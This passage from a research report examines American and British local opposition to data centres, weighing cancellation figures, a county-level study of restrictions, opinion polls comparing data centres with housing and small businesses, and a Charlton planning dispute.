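Even so, the cancelled projects were a small part of what developers had planned. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that the 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have needed at least 4.7 GW. Wood Mackenzie put all planned American capacity at 241 GW, a third of it under active development, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The cancellations therefore came to about 2% of planned capacity, or 6% of the capacity under active development.

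The share is probably higher for 2026, since Heatmap found that the projects cancelled in the third quarter alone were worth more than all those cancelled in 2025. It also found that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were cancelled, though that figure may be too high if Heatmap is more likely to notice a dispute once it becomes serious.

Heatmap compares the $260 billion in projects cancelled in 2026 with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to invest that year. The $260 billion is the full cost of campuses that would have taken years to build, and many of the developers were probably not among those companies, so opposition has not removed a third of that investment.

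### When local governments adopt restrictions

Miklian offers a more systematic test than the trackers do. The study combines four public sources into a list of 2,191 American projects, then matches it with 603 local restrictions adopted between January 2017 and October 2026. It covers all 3,222 US counties and county equivalents.

Of the 445 counties with a restriction, 256 (58%) had no recorded project. Another 147 already had a project when they adopted their first restriction, and nine got one only afterwards. The order was unclear in the remaining 33.

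Counties with a recorded project were still much more likely to adopt a restriction. About 27% did, compared with 10% of counties without a project. But most restrictions are in counties without projects, because there are more than three times as many such counties.

Nobody can count the projects that developers decided not to propose, so these early restrictions could be the largest effect of local opposition or make almost no difference. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, the council removed data centres from a redevelopment plan after a developer had suggested a small one but before anyone had formally applied, according to Data Center Frontier. The change probably prevented a data centre from being built. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium until 2031 although no specific project had been proposed, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). The moratorium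 may have deterred a developer, or none may have been interested.

Where a developer does announce a project, local governments tend to act quickly or not at all. In an average month, about one county in 1,000 adopted its first restriction. Miklian estimates how much a project announcement raised that monthly chance, compared with counties that had no announcement by then:

| Time since announcement | Increase in the monthly chance of a first restriction | First restrictions |
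|---|---|---|
| Months 0–5 | 1.76 percentage points | 33 |
| Months 6–11 | 0.38 points | 9 |
| Month 12 onwards | 0.49 points | 12 (up to month 24) |

The increase in the first six months is large compared with the usual rate and unlikely to be due to chance. But only about 12% of the counties with announcements (33 of 274) introduced restrictions in that time.

This result is about when local governments act and doesn't show that acting early works better. Miklian claims in the introduction that restrictions in the first six months are more effective at halting construction than later ones. The study's main test of construction can't show this, because it compares projects that faced an early restriction with all other projects, including those that never faced any restriction.

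### Whether early restrictions prevent construction

Miklian examined 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. For 110 of them, a local government in the same county had adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. By October 2026, developers had started building 16% of those 110 projects, compared with 47% of the others.

Most of that 31-point gap is probably due to the projects' ages. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, which left ten months at most to start construction, while many of the other projects had had years. A project announced in June 2026 would be unlikely to have broken ground by October even without local opposition.

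Miklian therefore compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size in megawatts. The gap shrank to 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.8 points fewer construction starts to 2.0 points more. The data are therefore consistent with either a substantial effect or none. Changing the six-month window to three, nine or twelve months also gave inconclusive results.

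The results look very different when the 110 projects are split by whether the county had any protest or other opposition on record before its first restriction.

| Projects | Number | Construction started | Adjusted difference from projects without an early restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early restriction | 788 | 370 (47%) | – |
| Early restriction, earlier opposition on record | 71 | 17 (24%) | 1.4 points lower |
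| Early restriction, no earlier opposition on record | 39 | 1 (3%) | 20.2 points lower |

Miklian expected fewer construction starts where residents had organised, but found more. The two groups with early restrictions differ by 18.8 points, with an interval from 6.7 to 31.1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The study does not show that protest helps developers, because its result has other possible explanations. One, which Miklian raises, is that a permit application can both prompt residents to organise and protect the project from a moratorium. Another is that some projects were little more than an idea, which made them less likely to draw a protest and less likely to be built, whatever the council did. Projects with no opposition on record may also have faced opposition that no journalist or campaign group recorded. The group has only 39 projects, too few to distinguish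 between these explanations.

Developers or officials cancelled 24 of the 110 projects that faced an early restriction (22%), compared with 71 of the other 788 (9%). This difference is weaker evidence that restrictions stop projects than it first appears, because the restriction clearly came before the cancellation in only eight of the 24 cases. In six, both happened in the same month, and in the other ten the cancellation came first.

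If a project was cancelled before a restriction was adopted, the restriction can't have caused the cancellation, but local opposition may have. Residents may drive one developer away and then ask for a moratorium to stop the next. This order of events therefore weakens the case that restrictions stop projects more than the case that opposition does.

The study may also underestimate how much restrictions affect the projects they cover, because it includes some projects that they don't cover. It matches projects and restrictions by county, but a city's moratorium doesn't apply to land outside the city, and some moratoria exempt the project that prompted them. The study counts a Nebius project in Independence, Missouri, as facing a restriction, although the city exempted it from a pause on new applications because it was already under review. Leaving out the Nebius project widens the estimated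 gap slightly, to 8.8 points, though the interval still includes zero.

### Claims about neighbours and local news

Miklian makes two other claims in the abstract with more confidence than the estimates support. One is that restrictions spread to neighbouring counties through a "strong proximity spillover effect". Where neighbouring counties shared an opposition group, a restriction in one raised the monthly chance of a restriction in the other by an estimated 5.8 percentage points. That estimate is based on only five restrictions, and its interval runs from a 1.2-point decrease to a 12.7-point increase. Later in the paper, Miklian calls this test inconclusive.

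The records of which groups were active in which counties are also weak. AI models checked 100 of them against their sources and found only seven fully supported and ten partly supported.

The abstract also suggests that local media access leads to more successful resistance. Residents had taken recorded action by the month of the announcement in 22 of 95 counties with verified news coverage, compared with 9 of 96 without it. But in the next five months, 11 of 82 counties with coverage adopted a restriction, as did 10 of 82 without it. News coverage may help residents to organise, but these figures don't show that it helps them to succeed.

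Individual cases make both ideas plausible. In July 2026 Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County had paused data centre applications. Seven weeks later the city of Waterloo, in another county, did the same. Waterloo residents had pressed for a pause after learning that the city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for a dollar, and they might have done so without hearing about Linn County.

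### Power, equipment and money

Many projects run late for reasons that have little to do with residents. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate looked at 140 projects worldwide, with 16 GW of demand, that developers planned to complete that year. Sightline expected 30–50% of them to be late, and the causes included power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as well as community opposition (Hiar, *Data center construction delays grow*, 2026). Only 5 GW was already under construction (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026).

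Sightline's range works out at 42–70 late projects, compared with only nine cancelled projects in its database at the time. A tracker that attributes every delay at a disputed site to opposition will overstate the effect of opposition.

The upper end of Sightline's range may be too high for the United States. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that forecasts data centre capacity, disputes the claim that half of the American capacity due in 2026 is running late, though it agrees that some large sites are. One example is a site for Oracle that has been delayed to 2029. SemiAnalysis had also reported a permitting deadlock involving the same companies, so a permitting dispute can add to other problems.

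These causes are hard to separate even with good records. For example, a council might postpone a vote for six months because residents object, and the delay might cause the developer to miss its grid connection deadline and lose its tenant to another site. The developer could truthfully say that it dropped the project because it had no power or tenant, even though the residents' objections led to both problems.

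Developers have kept proposing new sites despite the opposition. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals above 100 MW worldwide in the first half of 2026 and called the level historic. Vincent's *CBRE* (2026), an article on figures from the property company CBRE, reports that American construction also reached a record in those months. Only 1.4% of capacity was vacant in the largest American markets, so developers still had a strong reason to build.

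This shows that the industry has kept growing despite local opposition, but it might have grown faster without that opposition. Some developers may also be making more proposals because they expect some to fail.

Opposition can also fail completely. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later, according to Fortune. Even a refusal may not be final. Developers have begun suing over decisions against them, with some success, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

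### Whether blocked projects move elsewhere

Some developers find another site after a project is blocked. Tract found one in the same part of Arizona within three months. Data Center Watch treats a similar proposal in a different but nearby place as a new project, so it kept Tract's original $14 billion in its total for blocked projects. This rule makes sense for measuring whether residents kept a data centre off a particular site, but it makes the total a poor measure of how much construction the country has lost.

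If a developer has filed the same proposal in several towns, it can withdraw from the rest once one approves, and a tracker may record those withdrawals as victories for residents. The opposite mistake is to assume that a project has moved when its developer gives up in one town and another company later builds nearby, since the two projects may be unrelated.

Miklian does not follow developers to their next sites, and notes that longer follow-up is needed to tell abandoned projects from relocated ones. Tracking developers would be difficult because many use a new company with a generic name for each site. Opposition has been strong for years in northern Virginia, and CBRE found that Atlanta had overtaken it in capacity under construction. This is weak evidence that opposition pushes projects elsewhere, because land and power also affect where companies build.

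Some local governments expect projects to move. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, had received no proposal but adopted a moratorium after developers approached nearby communities.

If opposition pushes a data centre 50 miles away, residents who objected to noise or the loss of a particular field get what they wanted. But the move may not help those worried about electricity bills, because a data centre elsewhere on the same regional grid can add nearly as much to their costs.

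### Refusals and appeals in Britain

Miklian's results depend on American local governments' power to adopt restrictions, so they are weak evidence about Britain, where councils can't adopt a moratorium. The British disputes that reach the news are also no basis for calculating a success rate, because applications that nobody fights get much less attention.

Those disputes show that a council's refusal is a poor measure of whether opposition has succeeded. Under Data Center Watch's definition, Buckinghamshire Council's second refusal at Iver would have counted as a blocked project in 2024. A minister allowed the scheme on appeal the next year. Developers have won at least four such appeals since December 2024, including this one.

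A fair British count would therefore have to follow each application through any appeal and court case. It would also need to record changes to the schemes, since the Iver developers made theirs smaller before they won. Several of the largest Scottish and Welsh disputes, including South Gyle, Larbert and Cardiff, would count only as delays for now.

Even a complete list of refusals would not show how many data centres opposition had prevented, because some refused schemes would probably never have opened anyway.

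## How opposition to data centres compares with opposition to housing and small business

People also fight new homes, pubs and warehouses, but Americans object to data centres more than to most other buildings. In August 2026 the research firm Public First surveyed 2,007 US adults online about ten kinds of development in their community, including these seven:

| Development | Net support | Support | Oppose |
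|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | +43 | 58% | 15% |
| Solar farm | +25 | 47% | 22% |
| Warehouse | +21 | 44% | 23% |
| Shopping mall | +16 | 42% | 26% |
| Offices | +10 | 35% | 25% |
| Power station or other electrical infrastructure | +2 | 35% | 33% |
| Data centre | −20 | 26% | 46% |

The other three were roads, wind farms and train stations, with net support between +18 and +30. ITIF, the technology think tank that published the poll with Public First, favours building data centres, so it had no obvious reason to make them look unpopular. Even when asked about nearby land with no other viable use, 49% preferred to leave it undeveloped and 33% chose a data centre.

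The 63-point gap between housing and data centres probably overstates the difference in a real dispute. "New housing" can mean a few houses on the other side of town, and someone who supports that may still oppose a block of flats next door. The property company Redfin asked about particular buildings in people's own neighbourhoods, in two surveys of 4,000 US residents. The November 2025 results come from Redfin's *Nearly Half of Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Neighborhoods*, and the May 2026 results from MBA Newslink's *Redfin Reports Most Americans Say 'Not in My Backyard'*.

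| Share opposed to this in their neighbourhood | November 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centre | 47% | 53% |
| Converting single-family homes into smaller dwellings | 46% | 48% |
| Apartment complex | 37% | 39% |
| Mixed-use development | 31% | 32% |

In November, data centres were only slightly less popular than splitting houses into smaller homes, but by May the gap was five points. Opposition to data centres had risen by six points and opposition to each kind of housing by only one or two, so growing opposition to building in general can't explain the rise for data centres.

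Data centres also face more local opposition than power stations. In Gallup's March 2026 survey, 71% opposed a local AI data centre and 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, according to Fortune (2026). Opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner cites Heatmap Pro polling in which Americans were more likely to support a coal power station near them than an AI data centre.

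### Whether people object to AI or to the building

A coal power station does far more physical harm than an ordinary data centre. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this comparison that most opposition to data centres isn't about physical effects on the community. But people may overestimate those effects. A power station also supplies electricity, while a data centre uses it, so someone worried about bills could reasonably prefer the power station.

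Public First tested the role of AI more directly by asking whether America should build more data centres for particular purposes. Net support was +18 for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, +11 for storing government data, and −2 for training AI models. The size of the drop depended on who was answering:

| Group | Net support, banking and streaming | Net support, AI training | Drop |
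|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | +18 | −2 | 20 points |
| People planning to vote Democratic | +14 | −12 | 26 points |
| Republican voters | +35 | +22 | 13 points |
| Youngest adults | +16 | −7 | 23 points |

ITIF describes the result for banking and streaming as majority support, but the figure is 42%, with 24% opposed.

The question mentioned online banking, which nearly everyone uses, so some of the 20-point drop may come from people valuing that service rather than disliking AI. But the mention of AI probably did put some people off. Net support for an AI laboratory's office space anywhere in America was +5, lower than the +10 for an office complex in people's own communities, and offices don't use unusual amounts of water or power that could explain the difference.

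AI can't explain all of the opposition, though. Net support was −2 for AI training centres somewhere in America and −20 for a data centre of no stated purpose in the respondent's community. If people imagined an AI site in both cases, moving it to their community lowered net support by 18 points, nearly as much as changing its purpose from banking to AI. If some imagined an ordinary data centre in the second case, location had an even larger effect.

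The Change Research split test described earlier found a much smaller effect, with national opposition only four points higher when the question mentioned AI. The two results are compatible. Many people may already assume that a new data centre is for AI, so they would learn more from a promise that it is for banking than from a mention of AI.

Masley, a blogger who thinks many claims about data centres' environmental harm are misleading, argues that the backlash is mainly about the buildings. When Gallup let opponents give reasons in their own words, 14% expressed negative views of AI and 13% named specific AI concerns. Some people may be in both groups, so at least 73% did not mention AI. Masley also points out that Amazon's warehouses are popular. If people opposed data centres to punish technology companies, they would probably oppose the warehouses too.

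Masley admits that this conclusion would be personally convenient. People's stated reasons can also be incomplete. Someone asked for a single reason might write "water" even if they also dislike AI. The University of Virginia asked people how much each of five factors had influenced their view of data centres: quality of life, the local economy, AI development, the environment and local resources. Close to 80% of opponents said all five had.

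The UVA National Security Institute, part of the same university, ran an experiment comparing data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It interprets the results as showing that people judge the other facilities on their pros and cons, but use data centres to judge the whole AI industry. Public First similarly says developers face more than "ordinary local resistance to a large building". But its slides also list pressure on resources as the top worry, and water use as the critical factor when Americans choose between data centres.

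The best evidence against views of AI as the main cause of opposition is that heavy users of AI oppose a local data centre almost as much as non-users do. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 54% of non-users expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of heavy users, but heavy users were only four points less opposed to a local data centre. If views of AI largely determined views of data centres, the difference in opposition should have been much larger.

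Dislike of AI therefore seems to be a secondary reason for American opposition, though a larger one among Democrats and young adults. A developer that credibly promised not to train AI models might win over some opponents, but would still face objections to noise and to water and electricity use.

### Four explanations of opposition to housing

Researchers have studied opposition to housing for decades, and their explanations apply to data centres to different degrees.

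The economist William Fischel argues in *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001) that homeowners dominate local politics because a house is usually its owner's largest asset, and owners cannot insure it against a fall in price caused by new development nearby. They therefore resist even a small risk to the value of their homes. Fischel based the argument on economic theory and existing research on house prices and local government.

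Fischel's argument fits the family across the road from a proposed data centre. It would still fit if average house prices in the county rose, as Brookings found, because the family can't spread its risk across the county. But by the same argument, other homeowners have a reason to welcome a data centre, since houses a few miles away may gain value if the data centre pays for schools or keeps taxes down.

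Redfin's November survey suggests that property values don't explain public opinion more widely. MBA Newslink's *Redfin* reports that 39% of homeowners and 36% of renters supported a data centre in their neighbourhood, whereas Fischel's theory implies that owners would be less supportive than renters. This is a weak test, because the difference is small and owners and renters also differ in age, income and politics. Owners may still be more likely to organise or to hire a lawyer.

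Older people are more likely to own a home, but surveys disagree on whether they are also more likely to oppose a local data centre. In Redfin's May survey, 65% of baby boomers and 42% of Generation Z opposed one. Annenberg found the opposite pattern weeks later. In a February survey by Echelon Insights, people aged 35 to 49 were generally the most supportive, according to FXBG Advance's *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers*.

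A second explanation is that the people who speak at planning meetings are not typical of local voters. For *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer used minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns to match thousands of speakers to voter records. Speakers were older than other voters and more likely to own their homes. About 15% spoke in favour of new housing and more than 60% against it. Yet in 2010 the state's voters had voted to keep a law that helps developers build affordable homes over local objections.

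Meetings about data centres are at least as one-sided as those about housing, with 90% of public comments negative in the analysis mentioned earlier. But polls and ballots also show opposition to data centres, whereas a council that listens only to the people at a housing meeting may do the opposite of what most residents want.

Michael Hankinson studied renters, who have no house value to protect and should gain from lower rents. His paper *When Do Renters Behave Like Homeowners?* (2018) combines a national survey of about 3,000 people with an exit poll of San Francisco voters. In expensive cities, renters supported more housing across the city but opposed new market-rate homes in their own neighbourhood about as much as homeowners did. Hankinson attributes this to a fear that new buildings would attract richer people and push up rents nearby.

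That fear applies less directly to a data centre, which brings few new residents. Renters can still have reasons to object, because they pay electricity bills and lose if a data centre raises local house prices and rents. The bigger difference is that Hankinson's renters wanted more homes in the city as a whole, while most Americans who oppose a local data centre seem to oppose building them nationally too.

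In *Opposition to Development or Opposition to Developers?* (2019), Paavo Monkkonen and Michael Manville tested whether people object to new housing itself or to the developers who build it. They surveyed about 1,300 Los Angeles County residents on a proposed housing development and varied the arguments each person saw. Telling people that the developer would probably make a large profit raised opposition by about 20 percentage points, roughly twice the effect of an argument about traffic.

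This explanation probably applies best to data centres. The companies behind the largest ones are among the richest in the world, and Cole found that people rated data centre developers as more willing to break promises than other builders. But Masley cites polling in which only 5% of Americans strongly disapproved of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon, though 22% strongly disapproved of Meta. People can like a company's products and still resent it for profiting hugely from a site that benefits them little. Repeating the Los Angeles experiment with a data centre would show how much that resentment contributes to opposition.

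The building's own effects play little part in any of the four explanations. That is reasonable for flats, most of which are quiet once people move in, but it would be a mistake to treat a complaint about a data centre's constant hum as really being about house prices. In the Harvard/MIT poll that Axios reported, expected effects on quality of life predicted opinion better than electricity prices did.

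### Small business

A small business may need planning permission, a licence or both. English planning rules sort buildings into "use classes". A shop can become a café, an office or a gym without planning permission because all four are in the same class. A pub or a hot food takeaway is outside that class, so opening one in a former shop needs permission for a "change of use", and neighbours can comment.

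A venue that sells alcohol also needs a licence. Residents normally have 28 days to object, and the council can consider only crime and disorder, public safety, nuisance, and harm to children. If nobody makes a relevant objection, the council has to grant the licence.

Under American zoning, a café, like a data centre, may be able to open by right in one district but need a special permit in another. Many codes also have "home occupation" rules for businesses run from home, which commonly limit outside employees, customer visits, signs and floor space. In England, a home business usually needs planning permission only if it changes the character of the home, for example by bringing a stream of visitors.

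Evidence on who objects to small businesses comes mostly from individual disputes, and the objections tend to be narrow. In Charlton, south-east London, the owner of a former foundry site wanted to use it for outdoor events. The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, reports that police objected because the local station has no staff at night and could not cope with late crowds. An earlier closing time could meet most of that objection, whereas no single condition would satisfy someone who objects to a data centre's bulk, its power use and AI.

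Even small projects can cause long disputes. A developer wants to build four flats on top of the White Swan, a closed pub in Charlton. Councillors voted to oppose the plan on 1 December 2026, but a planning inspector will decide because the council missed its deadline (Chamberlain, 2026, *Greenwich Council will fight plan to build flats above Charlton's White Swan*).

| | Café or small venue | Block of flats | Large data centre |
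|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm to neighbours | Noise, smells and parking, mostly during opening hours | Shade, traffic and demand for school places | Possible constant hum, generators, very large buildings |
| Main local benefit | A place that neighbours can use | Homes, some of which local people may get | Tax revenue in many US localities, and few permanent jobs |
| What officials can ask for | Shorter hours or fewer seats | Affordable homes and money for services | Large payments, and limits on noise and water |
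| How easily the decision can be reversed | Easily: the council can review a licence, and another tenant can take the unit | Hardly at all once people live there | With difficulty: clearing the site is expensive, and lost woodland takes decades to return |

A data centre developer can offer a town far more than a café owner can. But a café depends on local customers and may close if it annoys them, while a data centre usually has none. Neighbours therefore have less influence over a data centre once it opens, and need to get written limits on it before then.

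Objectors have a weaker case in the comparison with housing. Permanence alone can't explain why people prefer homes to a data centre, because a data centre is easier to remove than an estate where hundreds of people live.

### The "not in my back yard" charge

Supporters of development often accuse objectors of "nimbyism", from "not in my back yard". The charge is that objectors selfishly push a necessary building on to somebody else. It depends on four claims:

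- Objectors want the thing to exist, or benefit from it.
- They would accept it somewhere else.
- It does less harm to neighbours than good to other people.
- Refusing it makes outsiders bear a cost.

Everyone needs a home, so people who oppose housing can hardly deny that somebody has to build it. By contrast, someone who thinks the country should build fewer AI data centres can consistently oppose the local one. Nearly everyone uses data centres, including campaigners, but using email doesn't commit anyone to supporting a large increase in AI computing.

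Most Americans who oppose a local data centre also oppose building data centres nationally, so only a minority would accept one elsewhere. In Cavendish's British survey, about half of local opponents would accept one elsewhere, although British opposition probably grew later that year.

In a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners, only 8% of American opponents of data centres lived near one (Fortune, 2026). This suggests that most opponents didn't form their views by living beside a data centre, though they may be thinking about a proposal for their own town. It doesn't show that distance makes people object, because few Americans of any opinion live near one.

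Milltown, which advises leading AI companies, found far less opposition to nearby data centres than other polls did in the same months. In its survey, 38% of respondents would support a data centre near their home and 34% would oppose one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Even so, 49% supported a moratorium and 16% opposed one.

One way to compare the harm to neighbours with the benefit to others is to ask whether the developer could compensate the neighbours and still want to build. Suppose 500 households live close to a $1.6 billion data centre and each would accept $50,000. Compensating them all would take $25 million, less than 2% of the data centre's cost. If the developer refused to pay even that, its claim that the benefits far exceed the harm would look weak. But some non-supporters in the University of Virginia's survey wanted far more than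 $50,000, so payments would not settle every dispute. Payments to neighbours also would not cover the costs to people who live further away.

Housing and data centres differ most in how much refusing them harms outsiders. When a town refuses 500 homes, the people who would have lived there have to pay more, commute further or share with others. They usually can't vote in that town because they don't live there yet. Building the homes 200 miles away instead wouldn't work, because people need to live near their jobs and families.

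When a town refuses a data centre, the people it would have served may not notice, because the developer can often build in another county and reach them over fibre cables. Approving the data centre can cost outsiders money, because households across a region share the cost of the power stations that supply it. An objector who blocks a data centre may therefore protect some outsiders, which is rarely true of someone who blocks homes.

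Some data centres have to be close to others, as around Slough, so they have fewer alternative sites if a community refuses them. A project that moves may also end up next to people with less time or money to fight it. If nearly every community refuses, too few sites will be left. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, makes a version of this last argument, comparing data centres with the highways that made cars useful and warning that the United States would lose investment and fall behind in AI. The argument gives state and national governments a stronger reason to make sure enough sites exist than it gives any particular town to accept a data centre.

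### How higher governments override a refusal

Governments override local refusals of all three kinds of building. In England, planning inspectors can allow homes, takeaways or data centres on appeal, though licensing appeals go to a magistrates' court. Ministers can also take over the most important planning cases. In June 2026 they took over the decision on a £500 million data centre planned for Brick Lane in east London after Tower Hamlets Council rejected it (Eichler, 2026, *Ministers call in £500m Brick Lane data centre plan*).

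Housing rules often make it easier for councils and towns that have provided for enough homes to refuse new developments. Under long-standing English policy, a council that can't show enough land for five years of housebuilding finds it much harder to defend a refusal. In Massachusetts, a law that voters kept in 2010 lets developers of partly affordable schemes appeal to a state committee, mainly in towns where less than 10% of homes count as affordable.

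Data centre overrides have no such quota, so a council can't gain the right to refuse more data centres by accepting some. West Virginia's law applies to any site the state certifies as "high impact", and England's draft policy would presume in favour of any qualifying project on the national route. A quota would be harder to design for data centres than for housing, because the need for computing is national and a town has no obvious fair share of it.

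States also override local rules on small businesses. A 2021 Florida law limits how far local governments can restrict businesses run from home. This is a much smaller loss of local control, since councils can still deal with problems such as noise and parking.

Respondents to the ITIF and Public First poll overwhelmingly supported a binding local vote on whether a data centre can go ahead, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds*. A permanent statewide ban was less popular but still had net support of +20.

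### Homes or a data centre in Charlton

People have objected to homes, a small venue and a data centre on the same former foundry site in Charlton. The developer GLI wants to build the data centre, which would cover 100,000 square metres, behind the houses of Atlas Gardens and Derrick Gardens. Work could start in 2028 and finish by 2033.

Greenwich Council and the Mayor of London hope for about 8,000 homes across the wider riverside. The council's *Major step towards London's next great riverside neighbourhood* also promises 1,000 jobs, schools and green space. In September 2026 Tom Creswell, the cabinet member for planning, told a council meeting that the administration opposed GLI's proposed data centre, "no ifs, no buts", because it would take too much space, harm the environment and be a nuisance to existing and future residents. GLI had not yet applied for permission, and Chamberlain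 (2026), in *'No ifs, no buts'*, notes that it is unusual for the council to declare its opposition so early. Creswell spoke for the administration, and the planning committee will still have to judge any application on its merits.

GLI's reply addresses several common objections. GLI says the data centre would be about 90 metres from the nearest homes, be quieter than the industrial estate it replaces, reuse its cooling water for up to 25 years, and "would not be used for AI" (Chamberlain, 2026, *New consultation into 'quieter' Charlton data centre opens*). The company also promises parkland and space for small businesses. The American results on banking and AI training suggest that the promise about AI could improve public opinion, if residents believe it. But the promise doesn't answer the council's main complaint, because a data centre for online banking takes up as much land as one for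 AI.

Residents have fought homes on this land too. The developer Rockwell planned 771 there, in 11 blocks of up to ten storeys. People in Atlas and Derrick Gardens fiercely opposed the scheme, as did the local MP, Matt Pennycook, who later approved the data centre at Iver as housing minister. Planning officers recommended approval, but councillors voted against the scheme. The committee's chair called it "reminiscent of Stalingrad", according to Charlton Champion's *Rockwell’s ‘Stalingrad’ plans for Charlton Riverside killed off*. The Mayor of London also rejected it.

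Rockwell appealed, and in 2020 the government upheld the refusal. London News Online's *Greenwich towers blocked by communities minister* reports that the government also blocked 804 homes in nearby Woolwich at the same time. Higher governments don't always side with the developer, even when the project is housing. Elsewhere in Charlton, however, an inspector allowed homes between Eastmoor Street and Westmoor Street that the council had rejected, and the first blocks were going up by October 2026 (Smith, 2026, *New housing blocks starts to rise at Charlton site near Thames Barrier*).

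GLI's data centre would be up to 30 metres tall, about the height of Rockwell's ten-storey blocks. Neighbours who disliked the flats for their height could consistently object to both. The council's position is harder to defend as support for housing, because it refused 771 homes on land where it now says homes should go. It could reply that it wanted lower or better-designed homes, but it has not got those either. The Greenwich Wire (2026) reports that developers have finished only two flats in the 14 years since the plans for the riverside began.

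The plot next door has permission for 1,200 homes. In August, four years after councillors approved them, The Greenwich Wire (2026) found the site cleared and fenced, with little sign of progress. Land values may be part of the problem. In *Greenwich*, a podcast on housebuilding (Fox, 2026), the borough's head of regeneration discusses why industrial land there can be worth more than housing land. If a data centre developer can pay more for a site than a housebuilder, refusing the data centre doesn't make it profitable to build homes there.

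Approving the data centre would still hurt people who need homes. The 771 refused homes were nearly a tenth of the riverside's target, and the council's draft plan already expects taller blocks elsewhere to make up for the lost land. Those blocks could provoke the same objections as Rockwell's did. The London Assembly's planning committee has asked the Mayor to help boroughs with such decisions (London Assembly, *Clearer rules required for London's data centre boom*, 2026).

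Refusing the data centre might not lead to new homes, because GLI could instead build a warehouse on the site, for which it already has approval. Homes would require a housebuilder willing to buy the land and a scheme the council was prepared to approve.
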